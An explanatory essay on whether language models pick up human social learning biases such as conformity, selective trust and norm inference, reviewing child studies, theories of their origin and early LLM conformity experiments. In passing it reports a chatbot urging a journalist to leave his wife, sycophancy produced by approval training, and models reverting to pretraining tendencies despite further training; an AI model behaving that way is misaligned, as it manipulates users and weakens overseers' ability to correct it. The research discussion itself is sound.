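# Do language models acquire human-like social learning biases from text?

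## Children's social learning biases and the question of an inborn basis

A social learning bias is a tendency to learn from some people, or from some kinds of content, more than from others. For example, children go along with majorities, trust some informants over others, and often assume that what they have seen someone do is what people ought to do. Many psychologists believe these tendencies are partly inborn. A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no genes or childhood. It gets its abilities from predicting text, most of it written by people. Does that training give the model similar tendencies, or does it only make the model good at describing and portraying people who have them?

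A disposition, in this sense, is a tendency that appears across situations without any request to play a part. A model is simulating when it goes along with a crowd because the prompt describes a character who would. A single transcript can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires purpose-built tests and a clear idea of what the human biases are, how large they are and where they come from. Psychologists disagree sharply about their origins.

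### The experiments with children

Children also overimitate, meaning that they copy steps in a demonstration that plainly do nothing toward the goal. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used a box with a reward in a tube that opened only at the front. A demonstrator first removed a bolt on top of the box and poked a stick into the hole beneath, where a barrier kept it from reaching the reward. Then she opened the front door and fetched the reward with the same stick. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear, so that the barrier was visible. Twelve young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary adjusted to what they could see. Those that began with the opaque box aimed a median of 59% of their stick insertions at the useless hole, but only 6% once they moved to the clear one. The 16 children,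 aged three and four, copied the useless steps with both boxes, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker inside and had left the room.

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to make copying useless actions as unattractive as they could. They trained 63 children aged three to five to spot pointless actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for calling these actions silly. The experimenter then opened a new, largely transparent puzzle object using both useful and useless steps, and left the child alone with it. A separate group of 62 children got the same objects without seeing him open them, and few of them touched the useless parts. Compared with this group, children who had watched had 147 times the odds of performing the useless step on one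 object, 22 times on another and 5 times on the last. Copying persisted when the experimenter said the study was over and asked the child, as a favour, to check whether a toy was back in its place. It also persisted after an explicit warning to leave out anything "silly and extra".

Lyons and colleagues conclude that children cannot help reading an adult's deliberate actions as causes, and so come to believe that the useless step is part of how the object works. Their best evidence is that when the useless action took place on a separate piece that did not touch the part holding the toy, children copied it no more than the group that had not watched. If children simply had an urge to copy, the gap should have made no difference. The result with warnings is weaker than it sounds, since it rests on 29 children split over two objects, and a non-significant difference in so small a group does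 not rule out that the warning helped somewhat. Horner and Whiten had instead suspected a greater susceptibility to cultural conventions, and Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a similar, normative account, in which the child takes the whole sequence to be how everyone ought to do the task. The behaviour therefore has at least two candidate explanations even in humans, the species in which researchers have studied it most.

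Selective trust is the preference for informants who have been accurate, expert or familiar. Koenig and Harris did much of the early work on it. In the classic design, which *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes, a child hears two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then give conflicting information about something new, and preschoolers tend to believe the one who was right before. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) used informants who differed in how often they erred, which makes the task harder. *Are children’s judgments of another’s accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* pools four studies with 374 children. Four-year-olds were at chance both in saying which informant had done better (49%) and in choosing whom to ask (51%). By age seven the figures were 88% and 80%. Yet the same seven-year-olds endorsed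 the better informant's answers only 59% of the time, so children can know who is more reliable well before they consistently act on it.

Children also respond to a speaker's confidence, not just to past accuracy. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew nothing about two speakers' records sided with the confident one on an average of 2.35 of 4 trials, a little above chance. Preschoolers who had first heard the confident speaker get things wrong sided with that speaker on 1.62 of 4, below chance. These shifts in the averages are modest, so many individual children must have gone the other way.

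Conformity means changing an answer or a choice toward that of a group. Haun and Tomasello, in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children* (2011), adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments with adults for four-year-olds. Four children who knew each other sat in separate booths with picture books that seemed identical. Each page asked whether a single animal was the daddy, the mommy or the baby of a family of three sizes, and the children answered aloud, one after another. On 12 of 18 trials the last child's book differed from the other three, so that this child heard three classmates agree on what looked like an obvious mistake. When the books matched, these children were right 97% of the time. When the books conflicted, they gave the majority's answer on 37.5% of trials, and 18 of the 24 did so at least once. (The paper's two figures for correct answers on the conflict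 trials, 61% and 52.8%, do not agree with each other, so the exact rates deserve some caution.)

A child might follow classmates because their answers are evidence about what is true, which psychologists call informational influence. The child might also follow them to be accepted and avoid conflict, regardless of what is true, which is called normative influence. Haun and Tomasello separated the two in a second experiment with 18 new groups. The last child answered aloud on some trials and pointed silently on others, so that only the experimenter could see. Children conformed on 31.5% of conflict trials in public and 9.3% in private. Some of that 9.3% is probably error, since the children also pointed to the remaining wrong animal, which nobody had named, on 4.6% of trials. This leaves little room for informational influence, which fits an earlier finding by Corriveau and Harris, reported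 by Haun and Tomasello, that preschoolers sometimes deferred to a majority of adults on television, except when their answer had an immediate practical use. But Haun and Tomasello's task was easy, and informational influence should matter more when a child is unsure.

Norm inference is the step from what others do, or how they react, to what a group requires or forbids. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested how little children need to see to infer a norm. In their stricter experiment, an adult pulled junk out of a trash bag, seemed amused by it, and did something arbitrary with it once, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood, without mentioning any rules. A puppet that had been "asleep" then moved the shell in a different way, with the same result. The researchers counted how often 48 three-year-olds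 protested. Over four such trials, the average was 0.94 protests when the adult had performed the action for the child's benefit, 0.81 when the child had merely happened to see a stranger do it on purpose, and 0.19 when the stranger had done it by accident.

The difference between the deliberate and accidental conditions matters most, because the movement was the same in both. The absolute rates are low, with less than one protest per four opportunities, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to speak up. Their definition of protest is also broad. It includes "You should not do it this way!", but also "Not like this!" and tattling to the experimenter, neither of which requires a child to have a general rule in mind. Other evidence that children infer what people should do from what people do does not depend on such coding. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023)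 reviews studies in which children between 4 and 13 learned that a group commonly listens to one kind of music, then disapproved of a member who listened to another kind and explained that this was not allowed.

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* defines prestige bias as preferential learning from people whom others respect, admire, copy or attend to. Others' attention is an indirect sign of skill, which is useful to a learner who cannot judge skill directly. Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed children two adult models, one of whom bystanders watched while ignoring the other, and the children tended to favor the one the bystanders had watched. This bias would go beyond good sense if people also copied the prestigious in matters with no obvious connection to what earned them their standing, a question that *The Big Man Mechanism*, a paper on prestige and leadership, treats as crucial.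 Prestige also influences chimpanzees. In *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010) let chimpanzees watch two group members solve the same foraging problem in different and equally difficult ways, and the observers preferred the method of the older, higher-ranking one with a record of success.

### Inborn or learned from culture

Researchers disagree about whether the tendencies that guide children's cultural learning are inborn, though they all agree that children learn the content of their culture, such as what to eat, how to greet people and which hats to wear.

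Some researchers hold that evolution gave children these biases. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely propose a specifically human adaptation they call "natural pedagogy". When an adult signals, for example by eye contact, that a demonstration is meant for the child, the adaptation leads the child to treat it as general knowledge about a kind of thing rather than a fact about one object. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his collaborators start instead from the population. They argue that natural selection should have favoured learners inclined to copy the majority and the prestigious, because copying the majority keeps groups uniform and distinct from one another, and copying the prestigious is an efficient way to learn useful skills. For norms in particular, the philosophers Sripada and Stich sketched an inborn mechanism that detects a norm in other people's behaviour, infers what it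 prescribes and passes it to a second mechanism, which stores it and motivates the person to comply and to punish violators. Later writers added prestige and conformity biases as inborn constraints on which norms the first mechanism picks up.

Two kinds of observation support the view that these biases have an inborn basis. First, some of them appear very early. The review *The development of social learning* reports that infants of about eight months already look longer where a reliable face has turned than where an unreliable one has. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds and found a surprise response when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who behaved differently. Second, children and apes differ. The Association for Psychological Science's *Toddlers Copy Their Peers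 to Fit In, but Apes Don’t* reports that two-year-olds switched their choice to match their peers, and did so more when the peers were watching, whereas apes did not switch.

Heyes thinks the inference from such facts to inborn machinery is much too quick. Norms exist in every society, but people with general-purpose minds could have reached roughly similar solutions to similar problems of cooperation. Norms matter enormously, but so does reading, and writing is too recent for evolution to have built a reading mechanism. Early appearance is evidence of inborn machinery only if a child shows the behavior before having had enough information to learn it. That is the linguist Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument, and Heyes points out that most defenders of an inborn norm psychology never make it. She suspects that children get plenty of information about norms. Parents reveal their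 attitudes in emotional reactions and casual remarks about other people, even when they aren't deliberately teaching, and an 11-month-old has had 11 months of exposure to these.

Heyes proposes that social learning biases depend on two kinds of psychological process. The first kind, which includes attention and learning from reward, is inborn but serves many purposes in many species. In studies she cites, hearing that others share one's judgement of a face or a piece of music activates the brain's reward system, and hearing that they differ activates areas that process punishment. The second kind is specialised for social life but learned from other people. Heyes calls these processes cognitive gadgets, meaning distinctively human ways of thinking that each child develops through social interaction and that cultural selection, acting on what people pass on to each other, has shaped over generations.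 She finds no good case of a social learning bias that is both inborn and specialised.

Prestige bias is an example. Heyes argues that in animals and in children up to about five, it may be only a matter of attention, because the high-status individual is bigger or louder, or because the child follows the gaze of others. On this view, at least some adult prestige bias is instead a deliberate policy about whom to learn from, which people acquire from their culture. The term would then cover two processes with separate origins. The finding that chimpanzees copied a high-ranking neighbour is consistent with this view, and it counts against the idea that prestige bias as such is an inborn trait unique to humans.

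Heyes can explain the infants' gaze-following as ordinary learning about reliable cues, but the contrast between toddlers and apes is harder for her to explain. Upbringing might account for it, and Haun and his colleagues said at the time that they were looking into schooling and child-rearing practices, but toddlers and apes differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of upbringing. The experiments on norms do not settle the question either. The three-year-olds protested about as often after watching a stranger as after a demonstration for their benefit, so natural pedagogy cannot be the whole explanation of norm inference, though *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) gives it a role in how firmly children hold the norm. These findings do not show where the underlying readiness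 to see a norm came from. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* calls majority copying "plausibly an evolutionarily prepared bias", and the evidence so far does not support a stronger claim. Heyes offers her account as a framework for tests between the two views and does not claim to have shown that it is right.

If a bias depends on dedicated inborn mechanisms, a language model that learns only from text has no obvious way to acquire them. It might still produce the behaviour, because the text records what people with the bias say and do. If Heyes is right, part of what a child acquires is a cultural product. People write down much of their culture, including advice on whom to believe, complaints about people who don't conform, and praise for experts, so text could contain some of what children learn from those around them.

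Even on Heyes's account, it is uncertain how much of these biases text could transmit. Cognitive gadgets, as she describes them, develop through interaction in childhood, whereas a model in training reads other people's interactions without taking part in any. Her view also implies that some biases should be easier to learn from text than others. If a preschooler's prestige bias comes from noticing who is loud and where others are looking, it has no direct counterpart in a system that cannot see or hear. Adults' reasoned policy of consulting respected people, however, appears throughout the written record. A model that favoured prestigious sources might therefore resemble a thoughtful adult more than a four-year-old.

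### How a language model comes by its behaviour

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called weights, of which current models have billions or more. Its input is a stretch of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Training begins with weights that hold no knowledge. The training program feeds the model text from websites, books, computer code and other sources, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts the weights slightly so that the actual tokens become more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, the quantity that this procedure pushes down is

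$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and zero when the model was certain of that token. The formula has no term for people, majorities or experts. If a model acquires a social learning bias at this stage, it is because the bias, or something associated with it, helped predict what people wrote.

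The result is a base model, which continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may produce an answer, more questions, or the rest of a quiz page, depending on what kind of document the question seems to come from. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which further adjusts the same weights. They usually train it on example dialogues in which an assistant replies well, then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones, as judged by people, other models or automatic checks. Post-training uses far less text than the first stage but changes the model's behaviour a great deal.

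Post-training also complicates the question about social learning. Human raters may prefer answers that agree with them, and a model trained to please them will defer to users for reasons that have little to do with any bias in the original text. An assistant's deference is therefore ambiguous evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Researchers with access to these checkpoints can give the same test to a model early in its training on text, at the end of that training, and after each step of post-training to see when a tendency appears.

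The word "learning" can refer both to changes in a model's weights and to the effect of a prompt, which influences what the model does next without altering any weight. If a prompt states that three earlier participants all answered B, for example, the model may become more likely to answer B. This in-context influence lasts only while the text remains in the model's context, and a new conversation starts from the same weights. These two kinds of learning are harder to separate in children. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* states its main finding in its title, and a group's opinion that still sways a child the next day must have left a trace in the child.

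Most tests of conformity or trust in language models present the crowd or the expert in the prompt, so they measure in-context influence. The model's tendency to respond to that influence is already in its weights, as a result of training. Similarly, the children in Haun and Tomasello's experiment faced three classmates who gave the wrong answer, but the tendency to go along with them predated the experiment. A child could have acquired that tendency over four years of living among people, in addition to whatever was present at birth, while the model's came from its training data and the procedure that fitted its weights to the data.

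## The theoretical case for and against learning the biases from text

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Whether this stage can produce human social learning biases depends on whether a model must resemble people to predict them. Some theorists think it must. Others hold that a model only plays characters who have the biases, that it passes on what people have said without a child's interest in whether it is true, or that the biases need inborn social drives that text cannot supply. A model might also follow others without any social bias, simply because their answers are evidence of what is true.

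### Predicting people who defer

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "All three of the older doctors said it was measles, so Anna wrote down measles." A model that gives the final word a high probability has a lower loss on it than one that does not. Written text is full of similar passages, in which patients accept a diagnosis, forum users drop an objection once a respected member replies, or a lone dissenter on a committee comes to agree with the majority. How such a passage continues depends on who spoke, how many agreed and how confident they sounded. To predict the continuation well, a model needs to learn a mapping from those facts to a change of mind that roughly matches the way people respond to them.

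The argument also requires that learning to predict a behaviour leads a model to produce it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain algorithms, describes this step as direct. When a model sees in pretraining that a certain token came next, it becomes more likely to output that token in the same context. He says nothing similar happens in people, who predict the sounds another speaker will make but speak by sending commands to the muscles of the throat and mouth. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, likewise call next-token prediction arguably a form of imitative learning. If they are right, a model that has learned how people yield to a majority should also yield when a prompt puts it in their place.

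The weak point in this argument is that a model can predict deference without deferring, just as a good poker player can predict a timid opponent without being timid. The text also includes heretics and cranks, and the model has to predict them too. Text is also an unrepresentative sample of life. People write about the dissenter who turned out to be right far more often than about the hundreds who went along with the majority, and Byrnes points out that much of the training data is fiction or data dumps. So the argument gives a reason to expect human-like biases, but little reason to expect them to be as strong as they are in people.

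Information about sources can also help prediction more directly. If an article attributes a forecast to a national weather service, the weather it later reports will tend to match the forecast. Matches will be less common if the forecast comes from a man who predicts rain when his knee aches. A model can lower its loss by learning which sources are usually right, without representing how anyone changes their mind. It would then follow good sources because they are usually right, as a sensible person does.

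### Following others as ordinary use of evidence

How far should a sensible reasoner move? Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model gives A a probability $p$. Then $n$ informants, each of whom is right with probability $r$ and errs independently of the others, all say B. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, takes a simple form when one works with the logarithm of the odds:

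$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - n\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

A model that is 90% sure of A starts with log-odds of 2.20 for A. Each independent informant who says B and is right 70% of the time lowers that by 0.85, so three of them lower it by 2.54, to −0.34. The probability of A is then about 41%, so the model should now treat B as slightly more likely. This shift requires neither a desire to conform nor extra weight on majorities.

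If the second and third informants just repeated the first, their agreement adds no evidence. The table gives the probability the model should still assign to its own answer in each case.

| Informants who say B | Independent of one another | All repeating one opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 62% | 79% |
| 3 | 41% | 79% |
| 5 | 12% | 79% |

Initial confidence also matters. A model that starts 99% sure should still be 89% sure after hearing three independent informants disagree. Experimenters who want to find more conformity than the evidence justifies therefore choose easy questions.

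Knowing only that a model switched its answer is therefore very little evidence of bias. Three independent informants should overturn 90% confidence whenever each is right more than about 67.5% of the time, and a prompt that mentions "three other participants" doesn't specify how accurate they are. The rate of switching also depends partly on how the experimenter reads out the answer. A model that gives its original answer a 41% probability and B 59% will switch every time if the software always takes the most probable option, but in only 59% of runs if the software samples according to the probabilities.

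An exaggerated response to majorities is also not a reliable sign of bias. Researchers who study cultural evolution often define conformist copying as adopting the majority's choice more often than the majority's share of the group would suggest. Suppose a learner with no prior opinion hears seven informants say B and three say A, and each informant is independent and right 70% of the time. The three A answers cancel three of the B answers, and the remaining four make B about 97% likely to be right, so the learner should almost always side with this 70% majority.

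A preference for accurate informants is a social learning bias even if the deflationary account is right and the bias needs no special explanation. It would count against the account if a model changed its answer without good evidence. Informants who are right half the time add nothing to the sum, because $\log 1 = 0$, so a model that follows them anyway is not weighing evidence well. Neither is a model that treats three copies of an opinion as three opinions. But such errors can also come from careless reasoning, so they do not by themselves establish a human-like social motive. A better sign of normative influence would be a model that shifted further toward the group's answer when the group was going to see its response, since an audience does not make the group's answer more likely to be true.

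### Characters without a bias of their own

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that a model has any beliefs or preferences of its own that a crowd could sway. They write mainly about base models. A developer can turn one into a chat program by starting the prompt with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script with what such an assistant would probably say. As the conversation grows, the user's lines add to the description or override it, so a user can steer the program into a very different role, deliberately or by accident. They also adopt the pseudonymous writer Janus's idea of the model as a simulator, which maintains a range of characters consistent with the text so far and narrows that range with each new line.

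They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the program to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would settle on something at the start, but the program settles on nothing and only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was and then has the program generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. (Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden internal monologue could let the program record an object in advance. Many current assistants do write out reasoning before they reply.)

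A conformity test may work the same way. A prompt in which several people give the same wrong answer resembles a description of Asch's experiments, and text about those experiments usually focuses on the people who gave in, so the model may answer as a subject who gives in. If the prompt reads like a detective story instead, the most likely continuation may be an investigator who sees what everyone else missed. On this view, which Shanahan and colleagues describe as "role-play all the way down", the model has no tendency of its own for either answer to reveal.

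But a simulator still has to output something when the prompt describes nobody in particular. If its answers lean toward the majority across many different prompts of this kind, the lean is a stable property of the weights, and therefore a disposition. Calling it a default character would not change what anyone should expect the model to do. Shanahan and colleagues accept something similar about agency. They think that once role-play has real effects, for example through e-mail, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does so starts to look a little moot.

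If the role-play view is right, the effect should vary greatly from one character to another. Researchers could test this by measuring how far a crowd moves a model's answers when the model is given each of fifty character descriptions, such as a nervous intern or a retired judge, and when it is given none. If the description accounted for nearly all of the effect, there would be little left to attribute to the model itself. But if even characters described as stubborn adopted the answers of worthless informants, something common to all the characters would need explaining.

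Post-training makes the distinction harder to draw. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the suggestion that ChatGPT is still a simulator and that its assistant is just another character, one that human raters have rewarded for being helpful, harmless and honest. Because that character appears in almost every conversation, it would be difficult to distinguish from a disposition of the model itself.

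Even when a behaviour plainly comes from text, its strength may have another source. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Shanahan and colleagues connect such episodes to the love triangle, a stock plot in the training text. Byrnes similarly says in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) that the chatbot reproduced human vices because developers had trained it purely by imitation. A commenter replied that this might explain the kind of behaviour, but not why this chatbot went so much further than other models of the time. Likewise, stories of people giving in could explain why models conform at all without explaining why one conforms far more than another.

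### Passing on culture without testing it

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that it is a mistake to treat language models as individual agents. They compare them to writing, print and libraries, which let people draw on what others have worked out. They distinguish mental processes that pass a representation faithfully from one person to another, whether or not it is true, from those that seek the truth by checking ideas against the world and revising them. Children do both. On this view, a model trained on text gets its abilities from transmission and lacks the contact with the world that truth-seeking needs.

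Yiu and colleagues tested the contrast with everyday objects. One problem was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, which goes with the sleeve but doesn't help, a plant pot, which looks different but would work, and an irrelevant succulent. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, and the 30 adults 95.7%. When asked only which object went best with the usual tool, children chose the matching object 88.4% of the time and adults 84.9%. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did nearly as well as people at matching objects but much worse at solving the problems, where they tended to choose the lid.

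Their other comparison used a virtual "blicket detector", a machine that lights up for some blocks or combinations of blocks. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting. The models received written descriptions of the children's trials and struggled to infer the rule. Because the models could not choose their own experiments, the comparison does not separate reasoning ability from the opportunity to experiment. All of the models are also long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

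Selective trust is a good test of the distinction between transmission and truth-seeking, which does not depend on those scores. Suppose a professor gets several checkable facts wrong and a schoolchild gets them right, and the two then disagree about something new. A system that only transmitted the culture's usual respect for professors would side with the professor, while one that kept track of accuracy would side with the child. A current model might well side with the child, because it can compare both speakers' claims with what it has already learned. Its training may also have included feedback from a source other than human opinion. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* describes a common form of post-training in which an automatic checker rewards the model when, for instance, its code passes the tests. Yiu and colleagues' sharp contrast therefore fits pretraining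 better than it fits the full training of a present-day assistant.

A system that only transmits patterns in its data should easily learn to overimitate, because it has no basis for dropping a useless step that usually appears in the sequence. Yiu and colleagues note that children who want to learn a skill leave out an adult's failed attempts and mistakes, and that psychologists dispute how much of children's copying is faithful transmission and how much serves an understanding of goals. They leave open whether large models copy as selectively. Hillier and colleagues distinguish emulation, which reproduces someone's actions and outcomes, from true imitation, which also models the intention behind them. They suggest that pretraining may only achieve emulation, and that this might help explain why it needs so much data. GPT-3 learned from over 200 billion tokens, about 2,000 times what an average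 12-year-old has encountered. This comparison is weak evidence, because children also learn by seeing and handling things, and they start with whatever evolution contributed.

### Social drives and where they come from

Byrnes agrees that models imitate, but argues that they do so for entirely different reasons from people. He says people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and he traces that desire to reward signals in the brain. They become more likely to try skateboarding when someone they admire takes it up, and less likely when someone they despise does. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from both kinds of people, without any desire to imitate them.

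His example in *Foom & Doom 2* is a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queueing gets it for him, and that nobody minds. These facts would not lead the observer to queue unless the observer already liked ice cream. Most people also pick up a hint of how one ought to behave, or of who looks foolish. The three-year-olds who objected to the puppet's way of moving a snail shell seem to have added a similar "ought" to what they saw.

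In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes proposes that this comes from an inborn part of the brain's reward system, which he calls Approval Reward. It acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other, so that one person's pleasure or displeasure makes the other feel good or bad. He thinks it also responds to the imagined opinions of people who are absent, and that this is why people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. He associates it with a few hypothesized groups of cells in the hypothalamus and says the details remain unsettled.

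Byrnes expects current language models to respond to norms and approval. He says they show behaviour typical of Approval Reward to some extent, because imitation of humans has shaped them so heavily. He declines to judge whether that behaviour is superficial or would break down in more powerful models. Finding that a model follows a norm would not refute him, because his claim is about how the behaviour arises and what a learner without Approval Reward would do on meeting a new norm.

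Alex Turner and Quintin Pope give experience a larger role. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, they see human values as influences on decisions, built up by past rewards and activated by particular situations. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, become more likely in similar situations, and over time what could be called a value of friendship develops.

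Turner's argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* explains why so much would have to be learned. Researchers find it hard to locate the concept "tree" inside a trained neural network. Similarly, the concept "death" probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot simply connect it to fear. If Turner is right, the same should hold for "expert" and "majority", and a bias toward either would have to develop from cruder rewards and a lot of experience. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, guesses that describing our inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

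Both sides think people learn their particular norms, but they disagree about how much of what people are born with is specifically social. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a subsystem that learns during life and a mostly hardwired one that supplies goals and rewards. He points to sociopaths who grew up in loving families as a reason to think that inborn drives are critical. Such cases suggest that a good upbringing is not always enough, but they do not show what is missing.

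Even if Turner and Pope are right about people, applying their account to language models requires a further argument. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduces shard theory as an approach that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. But *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, defines its subject as the values of systems that learn from reinforcement, and a model in pretraining receives no smiles or other rewards. Only the more general lesson carries over to language models, which is that complicated social tendencies can develop from simple beginnings if the experience is rich enough.

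The theory applies more naturally to post-training, which does involve rewards. Byrnes expects training on human approval to produce sycophancy, and cites OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. He thinks a model trained this way would behave differently from a child who enjoys approval when nobody is looking, although the two seem similar on the surface. He argues that if someone secretly pressed a reward button each time a robot followed a rule, the robot would come to want to be noticed following rules rather than take pride in following them.

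### Why deference in a prompt is not yet the absorption of values

A model could defer to experts and majorities exactly as much as people do and still lack an important part of human social learning. The influence of other people can last after they are gone and extend to situations they never mentioned. A girl who copies an older cousin may end up liking the cousin's music even after the cousin has gone home, and that taste then affects which bands she tries next. Byrnes gives a moral example in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, in which someone whose role models celebrate honesty comes to take pride in being an honest person.

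A model that switches to B when a prompt reports that three experts prefer B has not necessarily absorbed their view. The influence is in-context and ends with the conversation. The model may have learned only that text reporting such a consensus usually goes on to agree with it. Its deference is therefore evidence of a learned rule for responding to other people's views.

Lasting change in a model normally comes from more training, where models differ from people even more. People learn less from someone they despise, whereas ordinary training treats text the same whoever wrote it. A model might still become selective indirectly, by learning to produce a disreputable speaker's opinions only in that speaker's voice, while a trusted speaker's opinions affect its answers in general. The training objective neither requires nor rules out this outcome.

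Byrnes makes a related point in the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He thinks models are good at imitating both "Joe today" and Joe after a month spent on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But he thinks they don't imitate well the process that turned the first Joe into the second, at least not in a way that would carry over to a completely new subject. The same could be true of social learning. A model might write convincingly both as someone who trusts doctors and as someone who has stopped trusting them, without having whatever process changes one into the other.

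A commenter objected that this would be a failure to imitate people well, not a limit of imitation itself, since people learn. The commenter also wondered whether capable adults who could remember only the past hour might get a long way by taking obsessive notes. The objection has some force, because an AI system that saves and rereads notes can carry an expert's opinion from one session to the next without any change to its weights. The opinion's persistence therefore doesn't prove that the system has absorbed it. The opinion would also have to influence new judgements when no note reminds the system of it.

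To test for this directly, researchers could invent a question of taste and continue training a model on documents in which a respected figure and a disreputable one take opposite sides equally often. They would then ask the model the question in a fresh conversation that mentions neither figure. If the model favored the respected figure's side, that would mean the source's standing had affected what the model learned. The question should be one of taste because, on a question of fact, the model might have inferred that the respected figure was more likely to be right.

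### Tests that can tell the accounts apart

Five tests together narrow the possibilities, though none decides between the positions alone. In each test, the shift in the model's answer can be interpreted only by comparing it with the shift that the evidence in the prompt would justify.

1. Does the bias appear without a persona? If it shows up only when the prompt describes a timid or obedient character, it is simulation. If it remains when the prompt describes nobody, and in characters described as independent, it is a better candidate for a disposition.

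2. Does it appear in base models? If text alone is enough, the bias should be present before post-training. If it appears only afterwards, the rewards or the example dialogues are the likelier cause. Base models need careful handling, because a prompt written as a quiz, an interview or a short story can suggest its own cast of characters.

3. Does it carry over to unfamiliar tasks? A model may have read many accounts of Asch's experiments and how they came out. The blicket detector shows a way round this, since Yiu and colleagues used a new machine and new words precisely so that participants could not easily fall back on what their culture had already told them.

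4. Do the conditions that strengthen the bias in people also strengthen it in the model? Stated reliability, independence and difficulty should matter to any good reasoner. An audience should matter only if something like normative influence is at work, as it seemed to be for the four-year-olds who conformed in public far more than in private. Models can learn that pattern from descriptions too, so the result means more when the task is unfamiliar and the prompt assigns no character.

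5. What does training leave in the weights? Checkpoints can also show whether later training removes a tendency that text produced. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which language models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining, but it also describes the role of pretraining in shaping dispositions as understudied. Absorption needs the more demanding version of this test, in which researchers vary who holds an opinion in the training text and look for a difference once the speakers are gone.

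## Experiments on conformity to a majority

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch told groups of people that he was testing their eyesight. Each group had one real participant and seven to nine confederates, who were secretly working for Asch. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines was the same length as a line on a card. The right answer was obvious, but on certain trials all the confederates named the same wrong line before the participant's turn. Participants agreed with them on about 32% of these trials. The rate fell to about 5.5% when one confederate gave the right answer. These figures come from the summary in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which repeated the experiment with language models.

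People conformed more when the lines were closer in length, which looks like informational influence. That explains the effect of a single ally less well. If the answers are evidence, six wrong answers against one right one are still strong evidence for the wrong line, yet the ally removed more than four-fifths of the conformity. People apparently dislike being the only one to disagree. A language model has no obvious reason to dislike this, so its response to an ally is especially informative.

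### Putting the group into a prompt

Researchers usually simulate the group with a written transcript. In one of the first systematic studies, *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models from four families factual questions and kept the ones each model answered correctly. Each model then saw the same question in a dialogue where up to nine participants had all chosen the same wrong answer before its turn. Conformity rose with the number of participants. When the participants gave a random mixture of wrong answers, adding more participants made little difference to Llama 3 8B, so the dialogue format alone did not explain the effect.

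Models conformed less on questions where they had started out confident. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy and conformity had a correlation of −0.78 across 57 exam subjects. The base models conformed more than their post-trained versions in all four families, although the difference was small in two. This is some evidence that training on text alone is enough to produce conformity.

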